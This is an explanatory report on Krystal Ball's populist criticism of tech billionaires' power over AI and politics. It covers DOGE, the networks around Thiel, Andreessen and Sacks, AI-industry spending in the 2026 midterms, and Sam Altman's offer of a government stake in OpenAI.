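# Krystal Ball's criticism of tech billionaires' power over AI and politics

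## Who Krystal Ball is and what she argues

Krystal Ball (born 1981) is an American political commentator who co-hosts *Breaking Points*, a news and opinion show on YouTube and podcast platforms. She is a left-wing populist who sees politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a wealthy elite, and she wants to redistribute money and power. For more than a decade she has argued that the gains of the American economy go to a small group at the top, and she now applies that argument to the billionaires behind artificial intelligence. She says that a few very rich people own the leading AI companies, that their wealth gives them access to government, that officials reward them with favourable policy, and that the public bears the costs.

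### From a run for Congress to Breaking Points

Ball studied economics at the University of Virginia and then moved to East Liverpool, Ohio, a town once famous for its potteries. In a University of Virginia profile, she called her time there "most influential for me, politically". In 2010 she ran for the US House of Representatives as the Democratic candidate in Virginia's 1st district and lost to the Republican incumbent, Rob Wittman, by 64 per cent to 35. She then became a regular contributor to MSNBC, the liberal cable news channel, and co-hosted its show *The Cycle* from 2012 to 2015.

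In 2018 she began hosting *Rising*, a web series from the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. Saagar Enjeti, a conservative journalist who had covered the White House for *The Daily Caller*, joined her the following year. Both left in 2021, complaining of subtle pressure under a corporate owner, and launched *Breaking Points* that June. Ball also co-hosts *Krystal Kyle & Friends*, a weekly podcast, with the commentator Kyle Kulinski.

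Breaking Points usually pairs a host from the left with one from the right. Ball and Enjeti host most of the week, and Ryan Grim and Emily Jashinsky host on Wednesdays. Most of the show's money comes from paying members, who get full episodes without ads, and some comes from advertising on YouTube and the podcast feeds. The hosts don't read ads or talk to corporate advertisers. Ball explained this rule in *Krystal Ball on How To Fix American Politics and Media*, a Current Affairs interview she gave between the November 2024 election and Donald Trump's inauguration. If you take significant money from corporate interests, she said, "whether you know it or not, it's going to influence you". She reasons about politicians and their donors in much the same way, arguing that money can influence a decision without a corrupt bargain.

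Depending on members creates a different pressure. Ball said in the same interview that hosts with a direct line to their audience can drift into telling it what it wants to hear. She added that her own audience is mixed, with many viewers closer to Enjeti's views than to hers. That probably makes flattery harder. But the show sells memberships as support for independent media, and an argument about oligarchs suits that pitch.

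By June 2026 the show's YouTube channel had about 2.05 million subscribers and more than 1.2 billion views. In March 2026 the show ranked 16th among podcasts on YouTube in the United States and 72nd on Spotify.

### What left and right populists share

Enjeti has argued, roughly, that socialists and conservatives can both object to a few unelected AI executives deciding how the technology will change everyone's work. *The politics of AI are about to explode*, Spoken Goods' machine-made summary of a podcast on which he was a guest, reports his view that opposition to AI runs from Matt Walsh on the far right to Grim on the far left. The summary traces this opposition to a feeling of having no control over the technology. According to Enjeti, technology leaders make matters worse by routinely telling people that AI will replace them.

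His populist right is in tension with the "tech right", the technology founders and investors who backed Trump or moved towards the right. Its best-known members are Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Another member is the venture capitalist David Sacks, whom Trump appointed White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. KQED's *How Trump’s AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets* is about his position. In *Gilded Rage*, an interview with the writer Jacob Silverman, the economist Krugman (2025) spoke of a "hard right turn" among many of the biggest figures in Silicon Valley. Adrian Daub of Stanford University argues in Straight White American Jesus' *The Sunday Interview* (2026) that the politics of the tech world as a whole have not changed, but that a small class of billionaires has radicalised, partly in reaction to the demands for accountability that came with MeToo. Daub's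 account is easier for populists of either kind to accept, since it doesn't blame ordinary engineers.

Republican voters and the tech right also want different things. Jeff Stein, an economics correspondent and a guest on the 8 June episode of Breaking Points, *6/8/26* (2026), said that the party's base distrusts AI and the data centres that run it, while the administration had relied on Sacks and other industry figures to set its policy.

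Ball and Enjeti can therefore agree on a lot, sometimes more than their guests expect. In the Breaking Points episode *5/14/26* (2026), the left-wing policy writer Zach Exley proposed that the public take possession of AI companies as they fail. He quickly reassured Enjeti that he did not mean expropriation. Enjeti replied that he did not know why Exley thought he would object.

They disagree about much else. Enjeti is a Republican and a social conservative. Ball calls herself a leftist, supported Bernie Sanders for president in 2020, and told Current Affairs that those who compared Trump to Hitler were correct. Their disagreement about AI is narrower and concerns money. Ball suspects an AI bubble, meaning that investors price AI companies far above what their future profits will justify. On 8 June she said that AI was a bubble and would also be "extraordinarily transformational", much as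 the internet was both. Her reason for calling it a bubble was that many start-ups already used DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model, so AI might become something like a utility, with no American company able to charge monopoly prices. Enjeti said that he went back and forth. Customers were paying Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars although DeepSeek was available, and he took that as a sign that the American companies had a real technological edge.

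### Concentrated wealth before AI

Ball worried about money in politics long before she worried about AI. Her 2010 platform called for a lifetime ban on lobbying by former members of Congress, a ban on gifts from lobbyists, fuller disclosure, and an independent commission to investigate the influence of special interests. These proposals were meant to clean up government and did not address the distribution of wealth.

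In a February 2014 monologue on the distribution of wealth, later quoted in her first book and in her Current Affairs interview, Ball said that the country had "two economies, one for a thin slice of educated elite" and another for everybody else. She said corporate profits were soaring while workers had almost no share in the recovery from the 2008 recession. She was criticizing her own party, and ended by asking whether Hillary Clinton sounded like the right person for such a moment.

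*Reversing the Apocalypse* (2017), published after Clinton lost to Trump, turned Ball's complaint into a proposal that the Democrats return to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's public works and economic reforms of the 1930s. The interviewer, Nathan Robinson, summarised the book as arguing that Democrats had no good economic message, dismissed voters' pain, and failed to understand Trump's appeal. The proposal rests on Ball's claim that voters came to trust Roosevelt's government because he explained himself in regular radio talks and they could see the parks and bridges their taxes had paid for. Ball still held this view in 2024, when she credited the New Deal with beating back fascism, winning durable majorities and bringing the working class gains that lasted for years.

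Ball and Enjeti wrote *The Populist's Guide to 2020*, which set a populist-left reading of that year's election beside a populist-right one. They promoted the book on a podcast about political realignment that Enjeti co-hosted at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. The episode page (Enjeti and Kosloff, *The Realignment Ep. 24*) presents the conversation as a joint case for left and right populism and lists technology among the subjects on which American views were shifting.

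Her attitude to technology has changed over these years, at least where children are concerned. In 2010 she included the use of technology in schools among her education reforms. In May 2026, discussing a long fall in American test scores, she said that screens had pushed out books and board games, and that it was unfair to blame parents, who were "up against a multi-trillion dollar industry". The larger change is in whom she criticises. In the 2014 monologue she criticised corporations and the educated elite in general. In the 2024 interview she mostly criticised Democratic donors, consultants and television hosts, but she also said that the incoming Trump administration already amounted to "overt oligarchy". The oligarchs have been near the centre of her commentary on AI since.

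Ball uses "oligarch" to mean a very rich person whose wealth gives them unusual power over government, and she applies the word to tech billionaires as a group. Her usage is looser than Aristotle's. Wallach (2022) notes in *Fortune* that oligarchy literally means the rule of a few and that Aristotle also used it for rule by bad people, a debased form of government. Wallach judged that tech magnates did not meet that standard. In a November 2024 discussion on the radio station WBUR (2024), however, the host suggested that people who control consolidated digital institutions form "a kind of emerging oligarchy", and her guest agreed.

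### The argument about AI

Ball has made her case about AI almost entirely in speech, through daily episodes, interviews and guest appearances. *The Tech Bro-ligarchy*, a podcast listing on Anghami, includes an episode in which she discusses twelve hours of depositions from staff of DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting effort in the federal government. Citarella interviewed her under the title "Unabashed Left Populism" and advertised a bonus episode on AI and Musk.

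Current Affairs published an edited transcript that names each speaker. The Breaking Points transcripts are software-generated, do not separate the speakers, and sometimes render "Saagar" as "soccer". The automatic summaries are no more reliable. The one for 8 June attributes to Stein the remark that AI is both a bubble and transformational, but the speaker is plainly answering Stein and ends by asking Enjeti whether he agrees, so it must be Ball. Most of her remarks can be identified this way, from who is answering whom. This report uses "apparently" where the exchange leaves some doubt about who is speaking.

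Ball came closest to stating her whole argument in that same episode. Stein, who had reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was offering the government part-ownership of his company, suggested that the White House might use the proceeds to persuade a hostile public that AI would benefit them. It was apparently Ball who answered that so far people could see only "electricity prices going up and everybody's brains being rotted", along with "a bunch of oligarchs, plotting whatever evil plans they have". The "most straightforward reading" of Altman's motive, she said, was that OpenAI also feared a bubble and wanted to be sure of a government bailout when it burst.

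Her language is deliberately rough. She had told Current Affairs that ordinary voters don't deserve contempt, however they vote, but that people with power should get the "unvarnished truth" about what they do and why. She makes four claims.

Ownership of AI is concentrated. Later in the episode one of the hosts, apparently Ball again, said the coming sale of shares in Musk's company SpaceX would likely make him the world's first trillionaire, and that listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could create many more billionaires. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that populist politicians, particularly on the left, similarly describe AI as further concentrating wealth and power in an economy already rigged for the elite.

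In the 8 June exchange, Ball takes for granted that wealth buys political access. She argued this more fully about the Democrats, telling Current Affairs that their leaders prefer whatever course keeps their donors and interest groups in line. Her example was Kamala Harris, who announced a policy against price gouging during the 2024 campaign and then, according to Ball, ran away from it. Her claim about tech billionaires and Trump extends the same idea to the Republicans, except that some of the donors now hold office themselves.

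Access yields favourable policy, which for AI companies can mean being left alone or being rescued. Ball suspects a bubble, so rescue matters more in her argument than in most complaints about lobbying. If AI becomes a cheap utility, the owners cannot count on monopoly profits to support the value of their shares, and they need friends in government even more. She, or possibly Enjeti, said on 8 June that the companies believe the less anyone hinders them, the more they will profit. The same speaker made an exception of Anthropic, saying it had been "the most responsible on the safety front" and had prospered anyway.

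Ball argues that the public bears the harm, which some people already feel through their electricity bills and the effects of screens on their children. In May she called AI and gambling, which she named as the economy's main growth sectors, "predatory and exploitative of the American public". A crash would do further harm. On 8 June one host, apparently Ball, said that spending on data centres had overtaken all public infrastructure spending in the country and that "the entire economy is bet on this". Index funds would put SpaceX shares into the retirement accounts of people who had never chosen to buy them.

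These claims need different kinds of support. Share registers and company filings can largely settle who owns what. The two middle claims are about causes and are harder to establish, because officials might have favoured the industry even without its money. For example, Stein said on the show that Sacks and his allies believe the United States is in a fierce contest with China and that close oversight would slow the country down. The claim about costs depends on how they compare with what the public gains from AI, and on how likely the crash is.

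Ball treats the question of what to do politically as unresolved. She sees local campaigns against data centres as the one way ordinary people can apply pressure. But when she thanked Exley in May for his plan for public ownership, she said hardly anyone else had thought hard enough about the next step: "yes, we don't like the oligarchs, but what are we going to do?"

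## Tech money and influence in the second Trump administration

Ball called the incoming Trump administration "overt oligarchy" in late 2024, when she could judge it only by its donors and appointments. Since then, tech billionaires and investors have run a cost-cutting drive inside the government, steered AI policy from the White House and put large sums into the 2026 midterms. The evidence supports her criticism of their access to power, but is much more mixed on the results they have achieved with it.

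### How wealth becomes influence

Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, corporations and rich individuals have put growing sums into elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that this money affects who can mount a serious campaign and what the winner supports, and that lobbying extends this influence after election day.

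Ball puts more weight on what candidates don't propose. She told Current Affairs that Kamala Harris's consultants had done everything they could think of within the limits of a "donor aligned corporate Democratic Party model". On this view, a campaign can spend a billion dollars and lose, yet still serve its donors by proposing nothing that would cost them much.

Ball also sees influence in personal ties. She said that Harris's retreat from her policy on price gouging suited Harris's brother-in-law, Tony West, who was a senior executive at Uber. Ball offered no evidence that West had asked for the change, and her idea of influence doesn't require any. This makes her idea realistic about how people behave but also hard to disprove.

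Ball draws on her time at MSNBC to criticize media ownership. She told Current Affairs that producers there dismissed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal that became a central issue in 2016, because nobody they knew cared about it. She thinks consolidation and the decline of local news have made this class bias worse. *It's Time*, an unsigned post from her show Breaking Points, predicts more bluntly that billionaire-owned news companies will fail to report properly on "the graft and malfeasance" to come. The post also sold half-price subscriptions to a partner outlet.

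Tech investors own media. Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, renamed it X and campaigned for Trump on it. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks both invested in The Free Press, an online news company. Ball does not think independence from such owners solves the problem. She called the interviews that independent shows did with Trump in 2024 "uniformly embarrassing" and blamed hosts who wanted to stay close to power.

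### Musk and DOGE

Musk used all of these routes. Federal Election Commission records show that he spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 election, more than any other donor. Most of it went to his super PAC, America PAC, which paid canvassers to knock on doors for Trump in the swing states. Nobody can show that his spending decided the result, and Harris's campaign raised far more than Trump's. The reward is easier to document. *Peter Thiel and the Triumph of the Counter-Elites* (Weiss, 2024) reported that, a week after the vote, Trump announced that Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy would head the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Ramaswamy left before the work began.

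DOGE sent small teams into federal agencies to look for contracts, grants and jobs to cancel. Musk held no post that required Senate confirmation. After questions about his role, the White House announced that he was a "special government employee", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's DOGE takes control of federal spending* (2025). Such employees may work up to 130 days a year and keep their outside businesses. Musk kept his, including SpaceX, a large federal contractor.

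Musk saw DOGE as democratic, not oligarchic. In an Oval Office appearance transcribed in Rev's *Trump and Musk on Federal Workforce*, he said that a significant part of its purpose was "to restore democracy", because government needs a working feedback loop from the people. The argument has some force, since voters had just elected a president who promised cuts, and polling in early 2025 found more people for DOGE than against it, although a majority thought badly of Musk. But it doesn't explain why the campaign's largest donor should be the one to carry out the voters' wishes, or why he should help cut agencies that regulated him. In February 2025, while X was preparing a payments service, DOGE staff moved into the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates such services, and Musk posted "CFPB RIP".

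DOGE's savings fell far short of what Musk had promised. During the campaign, he had talked of cutting $2 trillion from federal spending. By the end of March 2025, he told Bret Baier of Fox News, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that the goal was to reduce the deficit by $1 trillion. DOGE eventually claimed about $214 billion in savings on its website, and reporters found large errors in its itemised list, including an $8 million contract entered as $8 billion. Total federal spending rose from about $6.7 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year to about $7 trillion in 2025.

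The target was never realistic, because pensions, health programmes, defence and interest make up most of the budget, while pay and benefits for the entire federal civilian workforce come to well under half a trillion dollars a year. Krugman, in *On Holding Elon Musk Accountable*, argues that DOGE slightly worsened the deficit. This is an economist's opinion, not an audit, but it is plausible because some cuts lose money, as when a tax agency with fewer auditors collects less tax.

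DOGE did reduce staff and programmes. It helped dismantle the foreign aid agency USAID, cancelled thousands of contracts and grants, and contributed to a fall of more than 200,000 in the federal workforce over 2025. In a PBS discussion on Musk's last day, the commentator Jonathan Capehart said Musk "took a wrecking ball to the federal government".

In March 2025, Ball and Enjeti devoted part of *Fed Says Recession Risk High, Tesla Investor Wants Elon Out* (2025), an episode of their show Breaking Points, to Musk's donations to Republicans who supported impeaching judges. Courts were then blocking parts of DOGE's work. The law caps direct gifts to a candidate at a few thousand dollars, so the donations mattered mainly as a signal of whom Musk might later support with much more money. The show's notes list the topic but don't separate Ball's view from Enjeti's.

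Musk's power did not last. He and allied groups spent more than $20 million on the April 2025 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and their candidate lost by about ten points. In May the historian David Nasaw discussed what he saw as Musk's failed attempt to act as an unelected co-president on CUNY TV's *Elon Musk's Washington Misadventure; 2025 RC Voting Guide* (2025). Musk left the government at the end of that month and within days publicly attacked Trump's budget bill. The bill passed anyway, and it ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas.

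Musk was an oligarch in Ball's sense, but he held his power only as long as the president allowed it, and he could not use it to stop the administration's most important law.

### The DOGE depositions

A lawsuit by humanities organisations over cancelled federal grants gave the public its closest look at how DOGE worked. Their lawyers questioned DOGE staff under oath, and videos of the testimony went online. In March 2026 Ball discussed twelve hours of the testimony on Matt Bernstein's podcast, *A Bit Fruity*.

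Justin Fox, a former investment banker, testified for about six hours. According to 404 Media's *I Watched 6 Hours of DOGE Bro Testimony*, Fox refused to say what he counted as DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). He admitted using ChatGPT to search government contracts for words including "Black" and "homosexual", but not for "white" or "caucasian". He also said a grant he had helped cut was "not for the benefit of humankind", then backed away from the remark.

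This is strong evidence about how the cuts were made. A handful of unelected people were deciding what to do with public money by searching for keywords, and at least one of them would not state the rule he was applying. It is weaker evidence that oligarchs use government to enrich themselves. Ideology explains these cuts better than profit does, since cancelling a humanities grant did nothing for Musk's companies and the chatbot Fox used came from OpenAI, which Musk was suing.

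Government lawyers told the court that Fox had faced harassment and a number of death threats after clips of the videos spread. Judge Colleen McMahon ordered the plaintiffs to take "any and all possible steps to claw back the videos", 404 Media reported. By then people had archived copies across the web, according to 404 Media's *The Disappearing DOGE Depositions*. Ball's rule that the harshest criticism should be aimed at the powerful is hard to apply to Fox, because he had power over other people's grants but was a junior figure in an operation that a billionaire had led.

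### Thiel's network

Remarks by Ball about Peter Thiel, Andreessen or Sacks individually are hard to find, and she mostly criticizes them through her arguments against tech billionaires as a group.

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the defence-software company Palantir, has exerted influence more through personal ties than through campaign spending. He backed Trump in 2016, when few in Silicon Valley did. He employed JD Vance at one of his investment firms and put $15 million behind Vance's 2022 Senate campaign in Ohio. Vance was elected vice-president two years later. Trump has also appointed people who once worked for Thiel, including his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, a former chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, and Jim O'Neill, who helped run Thiel's foundation and became deputy health secretary. Sacks worked with Thiel at PayPal.

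Thiel, however, gave nothing to Trump's 2024 campaign. Introducing him in a Hoover Institution interview that year, Peter Robinson said that Thiel was "staying out of politics this year", although he had helped to launch Vance's career. Thiel is therefore unlikely to have masterminded the campaign, and his former employees need not still take orders from him. Vance has praised Lina Khan, the Biden administration's competition regulator, whom many tech investors loathed.

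The objection works against the claim that Thiel directs the administration. It is much weaker against the milder claim that he helped decide, years in advance, which politicians would be in a position to rise. Weiss credits him with "big—and early—bets", and the early ones were cheap. His spending on Vance's Senate race was about a twentieth of what Musk spent in 2024.

### Andreessen's reasons for backing Trump

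Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz, supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 but says Democratic policy drove him away. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policies had become the number one threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. They called American technological supremacy a political issue as important as any other. Within two weeks both men announced their support for Trump. They objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains and to the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and plans for AI. Andreessen later said officials had told him they meant to leave advanced AI to a few large companies under government control.

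If his account is right, the policy came before the money. His concern for start-ups is also reasonable on its merits. The fixed cost of complying with a rule is harder for a company of ten people to bear than for Google, so heavy regulation can entrench the concentrated ownership Ball complains about.

But Andreessen's defence supports much of Ball's criticism. Investors who disliked a government's policy had the means to help replace that government, while workers whose jobs depend on AI policy had no comparable means. Andreessen's firm also manages tens of billions of dollars and has invested in OpenAI. Horowitz said in October 2024 that he would give money to support Harris as well, apparently more as a hedge than out of conviction.

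### Sacks and the state AI laws

Sacks gained influence most directly, by taking a job in the White House. Like Musk, he was a special government employee, and he stayed with his venture capital firm under ethics waivers. Critics have said that he stood to gain from the policies he set, and a KQED programme about his position made the same criticism. Sacks has denied any conflict of interest.

One of Sacks's chief aims was to stop the states from regulating AI. He and AI companies argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow American firms in their race with China. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, after Republican governors and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon joined Democrats in opposing it. An attempt to revive it in the annual defence bill also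 failed.

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened states that had such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and within two weeks New York's governor had signed a new AI law, the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on the largest AI developers.

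The industry got an executive order through its access to the president, but it could not win Senate support the same way. Companies that wanted a national law would need a Congress more sympathetic to the industry.

### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that it had raised $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, likewise reported that it aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

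The industry was divided, and its political money supported opposing sides. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in pre-election donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors, a total that covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. The division does little to address Ball's worry about who gets to decide, since AI money was funding both sides.

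The two networks opposed each other in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

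Leading the Future did worse in November. Stan reports that the most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The super PAC spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. AI super PACs in both camps spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. These totals date from 5 November, before the committees' post-election filings.

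The choice of safe seats was part of a wider pattern. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge also reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which one watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. The network did not respond to a request for comment.

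Cryptocurrency companies had set the precedent, again with Andreessen Horowitz among the main funders, and their results were similar. Their largest super PAC, Fairshake, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, from winning the Ohio Senate seat that Vance had vacated, but Brown won.

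The Democrats took control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to voters' anger over data centres. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion article by two organisers, treats the results as a defeat for the whole industry. Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

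Ball's comments on the Democrats suggest a reply, though she was not speaking about these elections. If donors matter mainly because politicians avoid offending them, then money spent on a losing candidate may still have been well spent. White makes the related point that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. But if victories and defeats both count as proof of influence, election results cannot test the theory, and the best available test is how legislators vote.

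Crypto passes that test fairly well. Fairshake helped unseat Brown in 2024, and the following summer 18 Democratic senators voted for the industry's favoured bill on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Some of them no doubt thought it was a good bill. In the same few weeks, AI companies asked the Senate to stop states from regulating AI and got one vote. Few people had strong opinions about stablecoins, but a senator who voted for the AI measure had to defend that vote to constituents who were already angry about it.

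## Sam Altman's offer of a government stake in OpenAI

While AI companies were losing in the Senate, Sam Altman was trying to win over the White House by offering the government a stake in OpenAI. Reporter Jeff Stein revealed the talks on 4 June 2026 and discussed them with Ball and Enjeti four days later. The offer matters to Ball's argument because it would openly tie an AI company to the state in the public's name.

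### What Altman proposed

Stein's original report for NOTUS, *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, relied on three people familiar with the talks. Altman first proposed the idea to Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in the weeks before the story appeared. AI companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the government might use the returns to pay a dividend to every household. OpenAI had already suggested a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in an April policy paper. But nobody had settled on a legal way to transfer the shares, and several of Stein's sources warned that the deal might never happen. One source said Anthropic was not discussing such a deal with the administration.

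Trump confirmed his interest the next day. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and would like AI better for it. His government already owned shares in chip, mining and quantum computing companies. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the government had often taken such shares in exchange for federal money that originally came without that condition. Altman was offering shares without openly asking for money.

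Stein said on the show that he couldn't remember the head of any company asking the government to make him billions of dollars poorer. But Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so the cost of a government stake would fall on the company's owners, who include Microsoft, OpenAI's employees and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation.

In July the Financial Times put the offer at 5 per cent of OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued that stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same proportion of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. No other developer had said it would join. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the deal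 would probably need an act of Congress and that some investors saw it as a PR stunt. Neither OpenAI nor the White House appears to have announced an agreement since, and from January 2027 Altman would have to get one through a Democratic-controlled Congress.

### Why offer shares for nothing?

Ball was very probably the Breaking Points host who suggested that OpenAI wanted a guaranteed bailout. The speaker said OpenAI "too" was worried about a bubble, and Ball called AI a bubble later in the conversation. Enjeti also mentioned being "too big to fail", but only near the end, as a new point.

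Stein was not sure about the bailout theory. If OpenAI simply gave the shares away, he said, the government would have no investment to recoup. He then partly withdrew the objection, conceding that ownership alone might make a rescue more likely. He was right to do so, because a government holding $42.6 billion of OpenAI stock would lose that much if the company collapsed, even if it had paid nothing for the shares. The gift would mainly change the politics, since no official would have to explain to taxpayers why their money had gone into OpenAI.

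The small size of the stake is a better objection. It is about 0.6 per cent of a year's federal spending, and spending $100 billion to protect it would not be sensible. Altman's fund would also hold shares in OpenAI's rivals. If only OpenAI failed, many of its customers would move to Google or Anthropic, and the fund would recover some of its loss through its shares in those companies. If the whole industry crashed, the government might step in whether or not it owned shares. It owned no part of the insurer AIG or of General Motors before it rescued them in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and it took shares as a condition of the rescue.

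Even so, a small government stake could help OpenAI well before any crash if it led lenders to expect a rescue. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies created by Congress, borrowed cheaply for decades because investors assumed the government stood behind them, and in 2008 the government did rescue them. OpenAI also has to raise enormous sums, and in November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the word, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

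Stein suggested that the AI companies hoped to soften regulation. He imagined the government putting $1,000 from AI shares into each "Trump account", a type of investment account Congress created for children in 2025, though he admitted the maths didn't quite work. Any rule that held the companies back would then shrink the payment, giving officials and voters a reason to oppose the rule.

Later reporting fits this explanation better than it fits the bailout theory. Weiß (2026), in *FT*, quotes the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI was seeking "to clear political obstacles" by giving the administration a financial interest. News of the 5 per cent offer came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, but Altman had first pitched the idea more than a year before the delay. Anthropic had worse trouble with the government, which used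 export controls to keep two of the company's models offline for most of June, and there is no report that Anthropic offered shares in response.

Enjeti suggested that a government with shares in American AI companies might protect them by banning cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek, and Stein thought this very possible. The speaker is answering a question addressed to Enjeti by name, so there is little doubt that the suggestion was his. He was speculating, and nobody has reported that Altman asked for a ban. Officials may restrict Chinese models even without a government stake. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees, citing security, recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

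Altman may also mean what he says about sharing the gains. His 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens. He wrote it before ChatGPT and well before talk of an AI bubble, which counts against the idea that he invented public ownership to secure a rescue. But under that tax OpenAI would have handed over 5 per cent of its value in two years and kept paying. His current offer would cost the company much less, and it comes when the company badly needs government support. Ball's reading is plausible as one motive among several, but it is not the most straightforward explanation.

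### Five per cent or fifty

Trump said that he and Bernie Sanders were not that far apart on economics. Stein objected on the show that their plans for AI were "very different paths". He guessed that Trump wanted 5 or perhaps 10 per cent of each company and would leave the current owners in charge. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had proposed a one-off 50 per cent tax on AI companies, payable in shares. His bill would put half of their voting shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose gains can go to the public. Steve Bannon, on the populist right, also wanted 50 per cent and dismissed anything smaller as "tip money".

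Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion. A 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million Americans, and a 50 per cent stake would be worth $500 billion, or about $1,470 each. These are the values of the shares, not yearly payments. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, each person would get about $6 a year from the smaller stake or about $59 from the larger one.

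Sanders's office promised much more, a $1,000 dividend every year from a $7 trillion fund. Paying that to 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, just under 5 per cent of the fund, which a successful investment fund could manage. But OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were together worth only about $3.6 trillion in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026), and half of their combined value is $1.8 trillion. Sanders's figure depends on including much larger companies or on prices rising much further. If Ball is right that AI is a bubble, the dividend would shrink when the bubble burst.

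For Sanders, though, money is only part of the purpose. NOTUS reported his argument that public ownership is critical to stopping "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" from dictating how AI transforms human life. A 5 per cent stake would give the government a share of any dividends, but other shareholders could outvote it on everything. With half the votes, it could in practice choose the directors and, through them, decide which models the company releases and how much it spends on safety. Altman's offer would therefore not address Ball's worry about who makes these decisions.

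A small stake could even add to the companies' influence. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government that was both shareholder and regulator might avoid safety rules that lowered the value of its own investment. This conflict of interest grows with the stake. If a rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on a 5 per cent holding and $50 billion on half. Sanders's supporters can answer that a government in control of a company could order it to be careful, but that depends on officials using their control well.

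Dean Baker, a left-wing economist who admires Sanders, thinks the plan's worst flaw is that it would give Trump control of the public's half. He told The Real News Network that the Supreme Court's recent rulings on presidential power would let Trump choose who ran it, however carefully Congress wrote the law, and that Trump would then reward his friends with jobs and contracts. Anyone who thinks billionaires already have too much influence over Trump has reason to take this objection seriously, though it is much weaker against a 5 per cent stake without control.

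### A bubble and a useful technology

Ball can consistently call AI both a bubble and transformational, because the first claim is about share prices and the second is about what the technology does. Stein gave her the example of Microsoft, whose shares were worth about 6 per cent of American GDP at their peak in 1999 and about 3 per cent after the dot-com crash. Yet nobody would now call the company a failure. He added that the chipmaker Nvidia had recently come close to 20 per cent. This doesn't prove that Nvidia is overpriced, because GDP measures one year's output in one country, while a share price reflects many years of expected profit from customers worldwide.

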